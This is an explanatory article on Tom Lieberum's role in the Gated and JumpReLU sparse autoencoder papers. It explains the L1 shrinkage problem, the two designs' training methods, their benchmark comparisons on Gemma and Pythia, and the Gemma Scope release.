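# Tom Lieberum's work on Gated and JumpReLU sparse autoencoders

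## Lieberum's part in the two papers, and the shrinkage problem

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into pieces a person might be able to interpret. For every token (a word or part of a word) it reads, a language model computes long vectors of numbers, called activations, at many places in the network. An SAE learns a large set of directions, called features, and rebuilds each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Work on SAEs is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a network does in terms of the algorithms it has learned.

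Tom Lieberum, whose own profile in May 2025 listed him as "Research Engineer at DeepMind", co-authored two papers in 2024 on better ways to train SAEs. In April, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Gated SAE. The same eight authors presented it at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine learning conference, as *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. In July, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced the JumpReLU SAE. Both designs address shrinkage, a fault in the earlier way of training SAEs that made them underestimate the strength of features.

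### Who did what

Senthooran Rajamanoharan devised both methods. The Gated design grew out of his conversations with Lewis Smith about shrinkage, and he and Arthur Conmy ran the main experiments and led the writing. Lieberum was fourth of the Gated paper's eight authors. According to its contribution statement, Vikrant Varma designed the SAE codebase and implemented it with Lieberum. Lieberum also drew the diagram of the Gated architecture and implemented the study in which people rated how interpretable the features were. János Kramár designed and analysed that study.

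Lieberum is second of seven authors on the JumpReLU paper and did visibly more of the work than on the Gated paper. Rajamanoharan again had the idea, worked out the training method and trained all the SAEs in the experiments. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues call Lieberum "instrumental" in scaling up the training code, which made it practical to iterate on a model with 9 billion parameters. (Conmy had scaled the code to Gemma, Google's family of open models, for the Gated paper.) Lieberum also ran the evaluations and the human rating study, and worked with Nicolas Sonnerat to design and build a pipeline that uses a language model to explain features automatically. Sonnerat led the effort to scale up that pipeline. Lieberum wrote the sections on interpretability and Appendix G, which extends the main comparison to more sites in the model.

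So the two ideas are Rajamanoharan's, while much of the code behind them, and most of the measuring in the second paper, is Lieberum's.

### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Studying a language model one neuron at a time mostly gives disappointing results, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network whose activations hold n numbers can represent far more than n concepts if each concept gets its own direction in the space rather than its own neuron. The directions cannot all be at right angles, so concepts interfere with each other, but the interference stays tolerable because only a few concepts are present on any given token.

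Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy network that shows the effect. It had to pass 32 synthetic features through a bottleneck of eight numbers, with each feature absent 95 percent of the time. After training, the network had dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22 well, nearly three for every available dimension. Looking at the eight numbers one at a time would not reveal 22 features. This does not establish that large language models work the same way, but Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not rest their case for the method on that. In their view, a faithful, sparse and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if superposition were the wrong account of some of the model's computation.

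The baseline SAE, which is the design both papers set out to improve, works in two steps:

f = ReLU( W_enc (x − b_dec) + b_enc )

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is the activation. The encoder subtracts an offset, multiplies by a matrix and adds a second offset, which gives one raw score per feature, called the pre-activation. The ReLU function sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output f is a list of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero if training has gone well. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction (a column of W_dec), sums the results and adds the first offset back to produce the reconstruction, x̂. There are many more features than numbers in the activation. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) trained 4,096 features on activations of 512 numbers.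 A learned direction counts as a feature even if no one can say what it represents.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f‖₁

The first is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a number λ that the researcher picks. A larger λ gives a sparser SAE. What the researcher actually wants to keep low is the *number* of active features, but a count is useless for ordinary gradient training, because nudging a strength from 0.80 to 0.79 leaves the count where it was and gives the optimiser nothing to follow. The sum of strengths does respond to the nudge, so it serves as a substitute. (The JumpReLU paper is about training on the count directly.)

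Baseline training holds every decoder direction at length one, because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty without getting any sparser. If the encoder halved every strength and the decoder doubled the length of every direction, the reconstruction would be identical and the penalty half as big. Repeating this would shrink the penalty toward zero.

### How to score one

Sparsity has a simple score, L0, the average number of features active on a token. Lower is sparser.

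Fidelity, or how well the reconstruction can stand in for the original, is harder to score. The approach in both papers is to splice the reconstruction into the running language model in place of the true activation and see how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token. The Gated paper reports this as loss recovered:

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

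Loss recovered is 0 percent for an SAE that always outputs zeros and 100 percent for a perfect one. Suppose a model's prediction loss is normally 3.0, rises to 8.0 when zeros replace the activation, and is 3.1 with the SAE spliced in. The loss recovered is then 98 percent. If zeros had raised the loss to 13.0 instead, the same SAE would score 99 percent without being any better.

That dependence on the zero baseline is a weakness. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that feeding zeros into a modern network takes it far outside the activations it normally works with, which exaggerates the damage, so they use the average activation as a tougher baseline. The JumpReLU paper mainly used delta LM loss, the rise in prediction loss, which was 0.1 in both cases above. This measure isn't divided by a baseline loss, so a poor baseline can't inflate it, but it is harder to compare across models or layers.

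Allowing more active features can raise fidelity, so a single pair of fidelity and L0 scores is little evidence of which method is better. Researchers instead train a series of SAEs at different values of λ and plot fidelity against L0. A Pareto improvement here means better fidelity at every sparsity level compared. Both papers use these curves to support their claims.

### Where shrinkage comes from

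The smallest possible case is enough to show the problem. Let there be one feature with a true strength of 1, and let the decoder direction already be correct, so that the SAE only has to choose the strength f that it reports. The loss is

(1 − f)² + λf

Its derivative is −2(1 − f) + λ, which is zero at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 1, the loss is lowest at f = 1/2, half the feature's true strength. The error there is 1/4 and the penalty is 1/2, for a total loss of 3/4, whereas perfect reconstruction at f = 1 would give a loss of 1. The lower activation doesn't improve sparsity, since one feature is active either way.

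If the feature's true strength is g, the same algebra gives f = g − λ/2. The penalty subtracts a fixed λ/2, however often the feature appears, so weak features lose a larger share of their strength than strong ones do. A feature whose strength never exceeds λ/2 disappears entirely. Statisticians have known about this effect for decades from the Lasso, a regression method with the same penalty (the first "s" in its name stands for "shrinkage").

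Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey drew the attention of people training SAEs to the problem in February 2024, calling it feature suppression. They trained SAEs on each of the six layers of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and compared the length of each reconstruction with that of the original activation. The reconstructions averaged between 84 and 89 percent of the original length in the first five layers, and close to 100 percent in the last.

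To correct shrinkage, they adjusted the SAE after training. They inserted a multiplier for each feature between the encoder and decoder, froze the encoder, and trained the multipliers and decoder further without the sparsity penalty. This reduced squared error by about 9 percent. Splicing an SAE into a model raises its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, and the adjustment removed 24 percent of that increase. Training only the multipliers, which changes neither the features' directions nor when they fire, reduced squared error by 6 percent and removed 16 percent of the perplexity increase.

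These gains are useful but close less than half of the gap. Wright and Sharkey also had to freeze the encoder, because whenever they let it train without the penalty, far more features became active and the sparsity was lost. Rajamanoharan and colleagues thought the approach was limited because, if the L1 penalty has already led the SAE to learn worse directions, rescaling afterwards cannot fully undo the harm. They wanted to keep the penalty from affecting the strengths during training.

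One of Wright and Sharkey's results also went against the simple theory. According to the algebra, a feature's frequency should not matter, yet fine-tuning scaled up the features that fired often the most, even after allowing for their strength. The one-feature case explains why shrinkage happens, but not how much each feature will shrink in an SAE with thousands of overlapping features.

### Measuring it properly

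Wright and Sharkey compared the length of the reconstruction with that of the original activation. This overstates shrinkage, because a reconstruction can also be shorter when the SAE is missing a feature. If the activation is (4, 3) and the SAE has learned only the first direction, it correctly gives that direction a strength of 4 and reconstructs (4, 0). The original has length 5 and the reconstruction has length 4, so the comparison shows a 20 percent loss even though no feature has shrunk.

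The Gated paper therefore uses a different measure, the relative reconstruction bias γ. The question behind it is by what single factor one would have to rescale all the reconstructions to bring them as close as possible to the originals. Formally, γ is the value that minimises the average of ‖x̂/γ − x‖², and solving for it gives

γ = average of ‖x̂‖² / average of (x̂ · x)

If γ is 1, no overall rescaling would improve the reconstructions. If it is below 1, they are too small, and dividing them by γ would improve them. In the one-feature example, x is 1 and x̂ is 1/2, so γ is (1/4)/(1/2), or 0.5, as it should be. For the SAE with the missing direction, γ is 16/16, or 1, which is also correct. When γ is 1, the average squared length of the reconstructions equals that of the originals minus the average squared error. An imperfect SAE therefore produces reconstructions with a smaller average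 squared length than the originals, even without shrinkage. Baseline SAEs had γ below 1, and Gated SAEs had γ close to 1.

The first published formula for γ was wrong. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, tried it on the one-feature case and got 1/√3, about 0.58, instead of the correct 0.5. The team had confused the ordinary reconstruction error with the error that remains after the best rescaling. The two are the same when γ is 1, so the mistake barely changed the numbers for SAEs with almost no bias, and the comparison between the designs still held after the correction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues fixed the equations and thank Marks in the paper.

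γ has a blind spot of its own. It is one number for the whole SAE, so if some features came out too strong and others too weak, the two errors could cancel.

### Shrinkage in 2026

Two years later, researchers still treat shrinkage as a problem when they train with an L1 penalty. In May 2026, Chaudhry and colleagues reported shrinkage of up to about 25 percent in magnitude with a plain L1 penalty on Pythia-70M, at an L0 of about 22. They proposed a new penalty that drops to nearly zero for features that are regularly active.

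The 25 percent is probably too high as an estimate of shrinkage, because their "shrinkage ratio" compares raw sizes. They also applied it to TopK SAEs, a rival design that keeps only the K strongest pre-activations on each token and has no L1 penalty. At an L0 of 128, the TopK SAEs scored 0.954 and explained 90 percent of the variance in the activations. An unbiased reconstruction that good would have a length of very roughly √0.90, or 0.95, of the original, so the TopK SAEs may have little or no shrinkage. The new design scored 0.876 and explained 85 percent of the variance, for which the same rough calculation gives 0.92. It may therefore have some real shrinkage, perhaps because it adds a second penalty, on the squares of the strengths.

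Bal's toy network allows a more direct test of shrinkage, which Gao and colleagues at OpenAI devised for TopK SAEs. Bal trained an L1 SAE and a TopK SAE on the eight-number activations, with about four features active in each. Then, on 5,000 fresh activations, Bal kept the same features active and re-fitted only their strengths to give the best reconstruction. In the L1 SAE, the strengths rose by 22.5 percent on average and the squared error fell by 91 percent. In the TopK SAE, the average strength changed by only 0.05 percent, but the error still fell by 65 percent. Much of the 91 percent drop could therefore come from ordinary imprecision in the encoder, which re-fitting would fix in any SAE. The one-sided rise in strengths is better evidence for shrinkage, and it appeared only in the SAE with an L1 penalty.

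Some researchers now choose their SAE design to avoid shrinkage. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of how language models reason, uses TopK SAEs specifically to avoid the L1 bias. Others keep the L1 penalty and accept the shrinkage. In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) describe shrinkage as a known effect of L1 but still do most of their experiments on ReLU SAEs trained with it, because they are studying a different problem, a mismatch between each feature's encoder and decoder directions.

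## Gated sparse autoencoders: separating detection from strength

The encoder of a baseline SAE computes one number per feature. The feature is active if the number is above zero, and the number's size is the feature's strength. Detection needs a sparsity penalty to keep most features off, but penalizing the strength of an active feature only causes shrinkage. The Gated SAE therefore detects active features and estimates their strength separately, and applies the L1 penalty only to detection.

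### Two paths through the encoder

The Gated encoder computes

f = 1[ W_gate (x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0 ] × ReLU( W_mag (x − b_dec) + b_mag )

The left factor is the gate path, which computes a pre-activation π for each feature and applies a step function that outputs 1 if π is positive and 0 otherwise. The right factor is the magnitude path, an ordinary ReLU encoder that estimates how strong each feature is. Multiplying the two, feature by feature, keeps the estimate where the gate is 1 and sets it to 0 otherwise. The decoder is unchanged.

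Giving each path its own encoder matrix would add 50 percent to the SAE's parameters. Rajamanoharan and colleagues avoid most of this increase by sharing weights. Both paths use the same encoder direction for a feature, and the magnitude path multiplies it by a learned positive number, exp(r). Each path has its own offset. A Gated SAE therefore has only two more parameters per feature than a baseline SAE of the same width.

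### The three terms of the loss

The step function makes training awkward. Like the count of active features, it is flat except where it jumps, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. A penalty on the gate's output would have no effect on the weights. Nor could the reconstruction error teach the SAE where to put the gate's offset. The Gated loss works around this:

loss = ‖x − x̂(f)‖² + λ ‖ReLU(π)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

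The reconstruction term on the left is the squared error of the SAE's actual output, and it trains the decoder and the magnitude path. The L1 penalty in the middle applies to the positive part of π, before the step function removes the gradient. Alone, this penalty would close every gate. The auxiliary term on the right prevents this by passing the positive part of π to the decoder in place of the actual strengths and measuring how well the result reconstructs x, so a feature that helps the reconstruction needs a positive π.

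Together, the penalty and the auxiliary term are the baseline loss applied to the gate path, so π shrinks. This does little harm because the step function keeps only the sign of π. In the earlier one-feature case, with λ = 1 and a true strength of g, the best π is g − 1/2. A feature of strength 2 gets a π of 1.5, which opens the gate, and the magnitude path can output the full 2. A feature of strength 0.4 gets a negative π and stays off.

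"Frozen" means that the auxiliary term uses a copy of the decoder that it cannot update. Otherwise the decoder would have to fit both the shrunken values of π and the real strengths, and the penalty would bias the learned directions. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues let the auxiliary term train the decoder, fidelity fell.

The separation is still incomplete because the penalty also acts on the encoder directions, which the two paths share. It does not act on the scale and offset that only set strengths, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about the Gated SAEs in its experiments. In ablations on a single one-layer model, two independent encoders did slightly worse than the shared design, and removing the scale exp(r) also hurt slightly.

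Running the decoder twice raises the compute for a training step by 50 percent. Training time usually rises by much less, because much of it is spent running the language model or reading stored activations from disk.

### A ReLU with a jump

Sharing weights has a neat consequence, which is that the two paths collapse into one. Let z be the magnitude path's score for a feature before the ReLU. The gate opens when the shared direction's score plus b_gate is above zero. Multiplying that condition by exp(r), which is positive, and then adding b_mag − exp(r) b_gate to both sides turns it into z > θ, where

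θ = b_mag − exp(r) b_gate

The encoder therefore outputs z when z is above both θ and zero, and outputs zero otherwise. If θ is positive, the output jumps from 0 to θ as z crosses the threshold. In the one-feature case, θ is 1/2. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney named this function JumpReLU in 2019, in work on defending networks against adversarial attacks. The July 2024 paper trains θ directly.

Neel Nanda, who helped lead the project, contributed a toy case to the April version that shows why a jump is useful. The encoder direction is fixed, and the feature is on half the time. When the feature is off, the score along that direction follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, because other features overlap with the direction and add noise. When the feature is on, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 0.5. A good encoder should return zero when the feature is off and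 the score itself when it is on.

A ReLU has a single threshold, which is both the cut-off for firing and the point from which it measures strength. With the threshold at 0, the strengths are correct, but the feature fires in half of the cases where it should be off. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces this to about 16 percent of those cases and misses only about 2 percent of the cases where the feature should fire. But the ReLU then measures strength from 1, so a score of 2 comes out as 1. Doubling the slope corrects that score but no other. A score of 3 becomes 2 × (3 − 1) = 4, and a score of 1.5 becomes 1. A jump function can cut off at 1 and still measure from 0, so it returns scores of 3 and 1.5 unchanged.

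The numbers in Nanda's example are illustrative, and he did not test it against real activations. Real features are probably active far less than half the time. The example also assumes that exact strengths matter, while Nanda suspects that most features are close to binary, with the strength tracking the model's confidence. Still, the example suggests why the weak activations of baseline features are often so noisy. The L1 penalty on a small false activation is very low, so a baseline SAE can keep its threshold low even though this lets some false activations through.

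### The benchmarks

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the designs on GELU-1L (a one-layer language model), Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. For GELU-1L, they trained SAEs on neuron activations inside the MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. For five layers of Pythia and four of Gemma, they trained SAEs on MLP outputs, attention outputs (attention moves information between tokens) and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results.

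Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the baseline SAEs 50 percent more features to equalise compute. On Gemma-7B, the baselines had 196,608 features and the Gated SAEs had 131,072. The baselines fell further behind when both designs had the same width. Each pair below, taken from the researchers' published tables, compares a baseline and a Gated SAE with closely matching fidelity or L0.

| Site | Gated: loss recovered | L0 | γ | Baseline: loss recovered | L0 | γ |
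|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B layer 20, residual stream | 97.14% | 12.3 | 0.997 | 97.15% | 27.8 | 0.879 |
| Gemma-7B layer 20, attention output | 86.55% | 18.7 | 1.016 | 78.38% | 18.7 | 0.759 |
| Gemma-7B layer 20, MLP output | 87.81% | 24.4 | 1.004 | 82.67% | 24.5 | 0.869 |
| Pythia-2.8B layer 28, MLP output | 79.96% | 47.7 | 1.004 | 79.05% | 95.2 | 0.941 |

In the residual stream at layer 20, the Gated SAE needed fewer than half as many active features for the same fidelity. The 97 percent figure makes both SAEs look better than they are, because replacing the activations at that site with zeros raises Gemma's loss from 2.54 to 19.59. Even after recovering 97 percent of that difference, each SAE adds about 0.49 to the loss.

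The main text claims a Pareto improvement "at all sites tested", but according to Appendix B of the April version, Gated SAEs outperformed baseline SAEs at all but one of the MLP-output and residual-stream sites on Gemma-7B. The NeurIPS version contains both statements. Neither version names the exception, but it looks like the MLP output at layer 27, where a baseline SAE recovered 95.05 percent at an L0 of 20.5 and a Gated SAE recovered 94.14 percent at an L0 of 20.3. The exception is slight, since the other baselines at that site recovered between 86 and 94 percent, and a Gated SAE with an L0 of 23.1 recovered 96.01 percent.

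The appendix's count excludes the attention outputs, where Gemma's results are messier. At layer 27, several SAEs scored above 100 percent, including a baseline at 127 percent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their training text differed from Gemma's own, and that replacing the activation at this site with its average lowered the loss. A score above 100 percent therefore doesn't indicate a better reconstruction, and the results there don't show which design is better. At layer 13, a baseline recovered 81.03 percent at an L0 of 68.8, and no Gated SAE in the tables did as well with fewer than 95 active features. That would be a second exception, but a minor one, because replacing the activations at this site with zeros raises the loss by only 0.014.

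Dead features are a more serious problem for the comparison. In the residual stream at layer 6, a Gated SAE recovered 95.55 percent at an L0 of 2.2, while a baseline recovered 95.28 percent at an L0 of 18.1, about eight times higher. But only 17 percent of that baseline's features were alive, against 94 percent for the Gated SAE. In the residual stream at layer 27, about 97 percent or more of the features in every baseline were dead. Extra width helps a dictionary little when most of its features are dead, and a better training recipe for the baseline might have closed part of the gap. Rajamanoharan and colleagues re-initialised features that rarely fired, and they describe feature death as unpredictable. But they searched for the best baseline learning rate only on GELU-1L. For the larger models, they rescaled the baseline's reconstruction loss and changed its learning rate without a further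 search.

The four pairs in the table are more reliable comparisons. In each pair, the baseline had more live features than the Gated SAE (about 174,000 against 128,000 in the residual stream at layer 20), so dead features do not explain those gaps.

Pruning might explain some of the gains from Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues concede that baseline SAEs tend to have many weakly active features, each of which adds one to L0, the count of active features, but almost nothing to the reconstruction. Setting these weak activations to zero after training would take little compute and would imitate the Gated threshold. They report no test of this, so the claim that Gated SAEs need half the L0 is supported only against unpruned baselines.

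### Does curing shrinkage explain the gain?

Gated SAEs had a γ close to 1, so they removed shrinkage in the aggregate. To test whether this explained their better fidelity, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze baseline SAEs trained on GELU-1L and learned a new scale and offset for the strength of each feature. The resulting SAEs have the same architecture as a Gated SAE but keep the baseline's directions and its choice of which features fire. The new scales and offsets removed the shrinkage but raised fidelity only a little, and most of the gap to the Gated SAEs remained. The researchers conclude that Gated training learns better directions in both the encoder and the decoder.

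Lewis Smith tested the decoders separately by replacing the encoders with gradient pursuit, a search algorithm that picked features and strengths from each learned dictionary. Gated dictionaries did slightly better at most sparsity levels, but the best baseline dictionary, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. The Gated encoders also came closer than the baseline encoders to the search's performance. So most of the gain probably comes from the encoder picking the right features for each token. It is harder to say whether that is due to better directions or just a better cut-off, because the rescaling test kept all the baseline's active features, including weak ones, and so could not separate the two effects.

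In July 2026, Bal reduced an L1 SAE's error by 91 percent by re-fitting its strengths separately for every activation. This seems to conflict with the result from Rajamanoharan's team, but Bal's method repairs any error in the strengths. Rajamanoharan's team learned one scale and one offset per feature for all tokens, which repairs only consistent errors such as shrinkage.

In a toy network this small, re-fitting would remove about half of the squared error on average even if the error pointed in a random direction, because it can adjust about four strengths in eight dimensions. This helps explain why re-fitting also removed so much of the TopK SAE's error.

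The percentages also measure different things. Bal's 91 percent is a share of the L1 SAE's own squared error. The "small part" in the 2024 test is a share of the gap between baseline and Gated SAEs, measured by the language model's loss, and Bal trained no Gated SAEs. The results don't conflict, and one of Bal's other measurements fits the 2024 conclusion. Re-fitting strengths cannot supply a missing direction, and the L1 SAE had a closely matching direction for an average of only 77 percent of the 22 features that the toy network represented well. The TopK SAE at similar sparsity had one for all 22.

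### Strengths with a sign

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, May 2026), from a team at Amazon Web Services, extends the gated design to negative strengths. Active features in a standard Gated SAE can only have positive strengths, so it needs two features for a pair of opposites such as "pressure too high" and "pressure too low", even if they are opposite ends of one direction. The sign-aware gate has two thresholds. A pre-activation above the upper one produces a positive strength, one below the lower one produces a negative strength, and anything in between produces zero.

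They kept the structure of the Gated loss, including the frozen decoder. When they removed the auxiliary term, 98 percent of features died and loss recovered fell to 27 percent. This is stronger evidence that the term matters than the 2024 ablation, which only unfroze the term's decoder.

If one feature can cover two opposites, a smaller dictionary should be enough. Wieciech and colleagues compared sign-aware SAEs of 16,384 features with Gated SAEs of 32,768 at three sites in each of two models, Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. At an L0 of 64, the sign-aware SAEs explained between 0.008 less and 0.022 more of the variance than the Gated SAEs. They also had a lower proportion of dead features, by 35 to 82 percentage points.

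However, the Gated SAEs in this comparison were poor. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, 73 percent of their features were dead at an L0 of about 59, compared with fewer than 6 percent in the 2024 Gated SAEs on Pythia-2.8B's MLP outputs. The models and training runs differ, and the 2026 version also reuses the decoder's directions in the encoder, so it isn't quite the original design. With both designs at 16,384 features, the sign-aware SAEs explained more variance on the MLP outputs but slightly less on the attention outputs and in SmolLM3's residual stream, where they also had more dead features. A blinded audit gave little support to the motivating idea of opposites, because a judge could rarely name opposite meanings for the two sides of a feature. Wieciech and colleagues now attribute the benefit mainly to capacity.

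In their September 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues agree with the 2024 team that better directions account for most of the Gated SAE's gain. They are more cautious about how the design ranks against its rivals, because comparisons with TopK differ in how they match widths, measure fidelity and handle dead features, and the ranking depends on those choices. End-to-end training, which trains an SAE to preserve the language model's predictions as well as or instead of its activations, also roughly halves L0 relative to an L1 baseline. Shi and colleagues found no matched comparison between end-to-end training and the Gated SAE, and no test of whether the two gains are additive.

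## JumpReLU sparse autoencoders: learning a threshold for each feature

A Gated SAE with shared weights has a jump in its activation function, but training sets the jump's position only indirectly. The JumpReLU SAE has an explicit threshold for each feature, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues train these thresholds directly on L0, without an L1 penalty or auxiliary term.

### The activation and the loss

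Let z be a feature's pre-activation and θ its threshold, a positive number. Then

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

With a threshold of 1, a score of 0.95 becomes 0 and a score of 1.05 stays 1.05. Everything else in the SAE follows the baseline design, so the thresholds are the only new parameters. The loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f‖₀

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of features active on the token. An active feature costs λ whatever its strength, so the SAE gains nothing by reporting a lower one. Longer decoder directions would not lower the penalty either. (The team kept them at length one anyway, and later found that dropping the constraint left the curves of fidelity against sparsity unchanged.)

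The one-feature case shows the difference from L1. Suppose the decoder direction is correct and the encoder's score equals the feature's true strength g. Leaving the feature off adds g² to the loss as squared error, and turning it on adds a penalty of λ, so the best threshold is √λ. With λ = 0.25, a feature weaker than 0.5 is set to zero and a stronger one keeps its full strength. An L1 penalty with the same λ would subtract 0.125 from the strength of every feature it left on.

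### A gradient that exists only on average

On a single token, the loss is flat in the threshold. If a feature's score is 2 and its threshold moves from 1 to 1.01, the feature stays on at strength 2, and neither the reconstruction nor the number of active features changes.

Across many tokens, though, a few scores will lie between 1 and 1.01, and the move switches the feature off on those tokens. Their share of the total is about 0.01 × p(1), where p is the probability density of the feature's scores. On each of them the penalty falls by λ, and the squared error rises by whatever the feature had been removing. The expected loss therefore does have a slope:

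gradient = (average of I where the score equals θ, minus λ) × p(θ)

I = 2θ d · (x − x̂)

Here d is the feature's decoder direction, and I is how much the squared reconstruction error falls when the feature fires at strength θ. Let r be the part of the activation that the other features leave unexplained. The squared error is ‖r‖² with the feature off and ‖r − θd‖² with it on, so turning the feature on reduces the error by 2θ d·r − θ². This equals I if x̂ includes the feature at half strength, which is the paper's convention for a score exactly at the threshold.

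When the benefit exceeds λ, the gradient is positive and training lowers the threshold, so the feature fires more often. Training raises the threshold when the benefit is less than λ. The threshold settles where a feature that only just fires reduces the squared error by λ.

### Counting the scores near the threshold

No score in a batch of training data is likely to equal θ exactly, so the trainer has to use scores that come close. A straight-through estimator does this. It is an old device for training through a step function, in which the forward pass uses the real step and the backward pass substitutes an invented slope for the true slope of zero. In a JumpReLU SAE, the invented slope applies only to scores within a window of width ε centred on the threshold. It is −1/ε for the count of active features and −θ/ε for the feature's strength. Rajamanoharan and colleagues showed that, with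 these slopes, ordinary training software computes the following for a batch of N tokens:

estimated gradient = (1 / Nε) × the sum of (I − λ) over the scores in the window

This is a kernel density estimate, a standard way to estimate a density from samples, applied to the gradient of the expected loss.

Take a threshold of 1, a window of width 0.2, a λ of 0.6 and four tokens with scores of 0.3, 0.95, 1.05 and 2. The window runs from 0.9 to 1.1 and contains two scores. If I is 0.5 for one and 0.3 for the other, the estimate is

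(1 / (4 × 0.2)) × ((0.5 − 0.6) + (0.3 − 0.6)) = 1.25 × (−0.4) = −0.5

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the threshold rises. Near the threshold, the feature reduces the squared error by 0.4 on average but adds a sparsity penalty of 0.6. The scores of 0.3 and 2 don't affect the threshold.

The L0 penalty reaches only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights learn purely to reconstruct, as they do in a TopK SAE.

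In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that a wide window gave good sparsity but worse fidelity, because it biased the estimate. A narrow window made the estimate so noisy that the thresholds could fail to train, and the SAEs did not become sparse. Both papers settled on a width of 0.001, with activations rescaled to a mean squared length of 1 so that the same setting would work at different layers. The window's shape hardly matters, since triangular and Gaussian weightings gave similar results to a plain cut-off.

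### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of Gemma 2 9B at layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE had about 131,000 features and was trained on 8 billion tokens. At equal L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently had a lower delta LM loss than Gated SAEs, and they matched or slightly beat TopK SAEs.

Dead features complicated the earlier comparison between Gated and baseline SAEs, but they are less of a concern here. With the original Gated loss, about 40 percent of features were dead at layer 20, despite re-initialisation during training. The team also trained Gated SAEs with a modified penalty that weights each feature's strength by the length of its decoder direction, which avoids dead features without re-initialisation. These SAEs did about as well as the original Gated ones, so JumpReLU's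 lead doesn't depend on dead features in the Gated SAEs.

JumpReLU's lead over TopK is small. The abstract describes "state-of-the-art" fidelity, the discussion describes "a mild improvement", and the team's announcement, *JumpReLU SAEs Early Access to Gemma 2 SAEs*, uses the phrase "(narrowly) state of the art". Training efficiency is a better argument for JumpReLU. A JumpReLU SAE decodes once per training step, where a Gated SAE decodes twice, and unlike a TopK SAE, it doesn't need to sort scores to find the K largest. It can also be trained toward a chosen L0, which is TopK's main convenience. When the team replaced the penalty with λ(L0/target − 1)², the resulting SAEs came close to their targets, with a similar trade-off between sparsity and fidelity.

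The L0 penalty seems to matter as well as the jump. When the team kept the jump but penalised L1 instead of L0, the results got worse and were not significantly better than those of Gated SAEs.

L0 counts every active feature equally, however little it affects the language model. Lieberum's appendix therefore examines how evenly the active features share their influence on the prediction of the correct next token. In all three designs, this influence was more diffuse at higher L0. The effect seemed strongest in TopK SAEs, while Gated and JumpReLU SAEs behaved almost identically except in the residual stream at layer 31. The paper warns against using these results to judge feature quality, but they do suggest that JumpReLU's advantage over Gated SAEs at equal L0 doesn't come from spreading influence differently.

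All of the published comparisons use one language model. The team says preliminary experiments on the Pythia models gave very similar results, but the paper does not present them. The method also adds two settings, the window width and the starting threshold. The team used 0.001 for both and reports that this value transferred well from one-layer models up to Gemma 2 9B.

### Gemma Scope

A month after the JumpReLU paper, DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Gemma 2, with Lieberum as first author. The SAEs cover three sites in every layer of the 2B and 9B models and selected layers of the 27B model. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting the versions at different sparsity levels, and more than 30 million features. Individual SAEs range from about 16,000 features to about a million.

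Lieberum and colleagues say they chose JumpReLU because it gives a slight Pareto improvement over other designs and, unlike TopK, can use more features on some tokens than on others.

Much of the work was engineering. Training used over 20 percent of the compute that went into GPT-3, and the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). They calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as generating them again. SAEs train so quickly that reading the data becomes the bottleneck. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B required reading more than a gibibyte per second, so the team built servers that fed the same data to several training jobs at once.

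Delta LM loss was consistently higher for SAEs on the residual stream than for those on MLP or attention outputs, although all three left roughly comparable shares of the variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suspect the reason is that everything later in the network depends on the residual stream, whereas a single layer's output is usually a small part of it. An SAE on an MLP output can therefore have a low delta LM loss even if it reconstructs that output fairly poorly.

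### Features that fire on too many tokens

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both have more features that fire on over 10 percent of tokens than Gated SAEs do. In the 2024 experiments, these made up fewer than 0.06 percent of features, or at most about 78 out of 131,000. Even 78 features that each fire on a tenth of tokens would add nearly 8 to L0, in SAEs whose L0 was below 100. But Gated SAEs had about as many features that fired on over 1 percent of tokens as JumpReLU SAEs did, and considerably more in the least sparse range.

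In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, including Lieberum, traced the problem to the L0 penalty. Average L0 is the sum of all the features' firing frequencies, so the penalty depends on their mean but not their spread. One feature that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 50 features that fire on 1 percent each.

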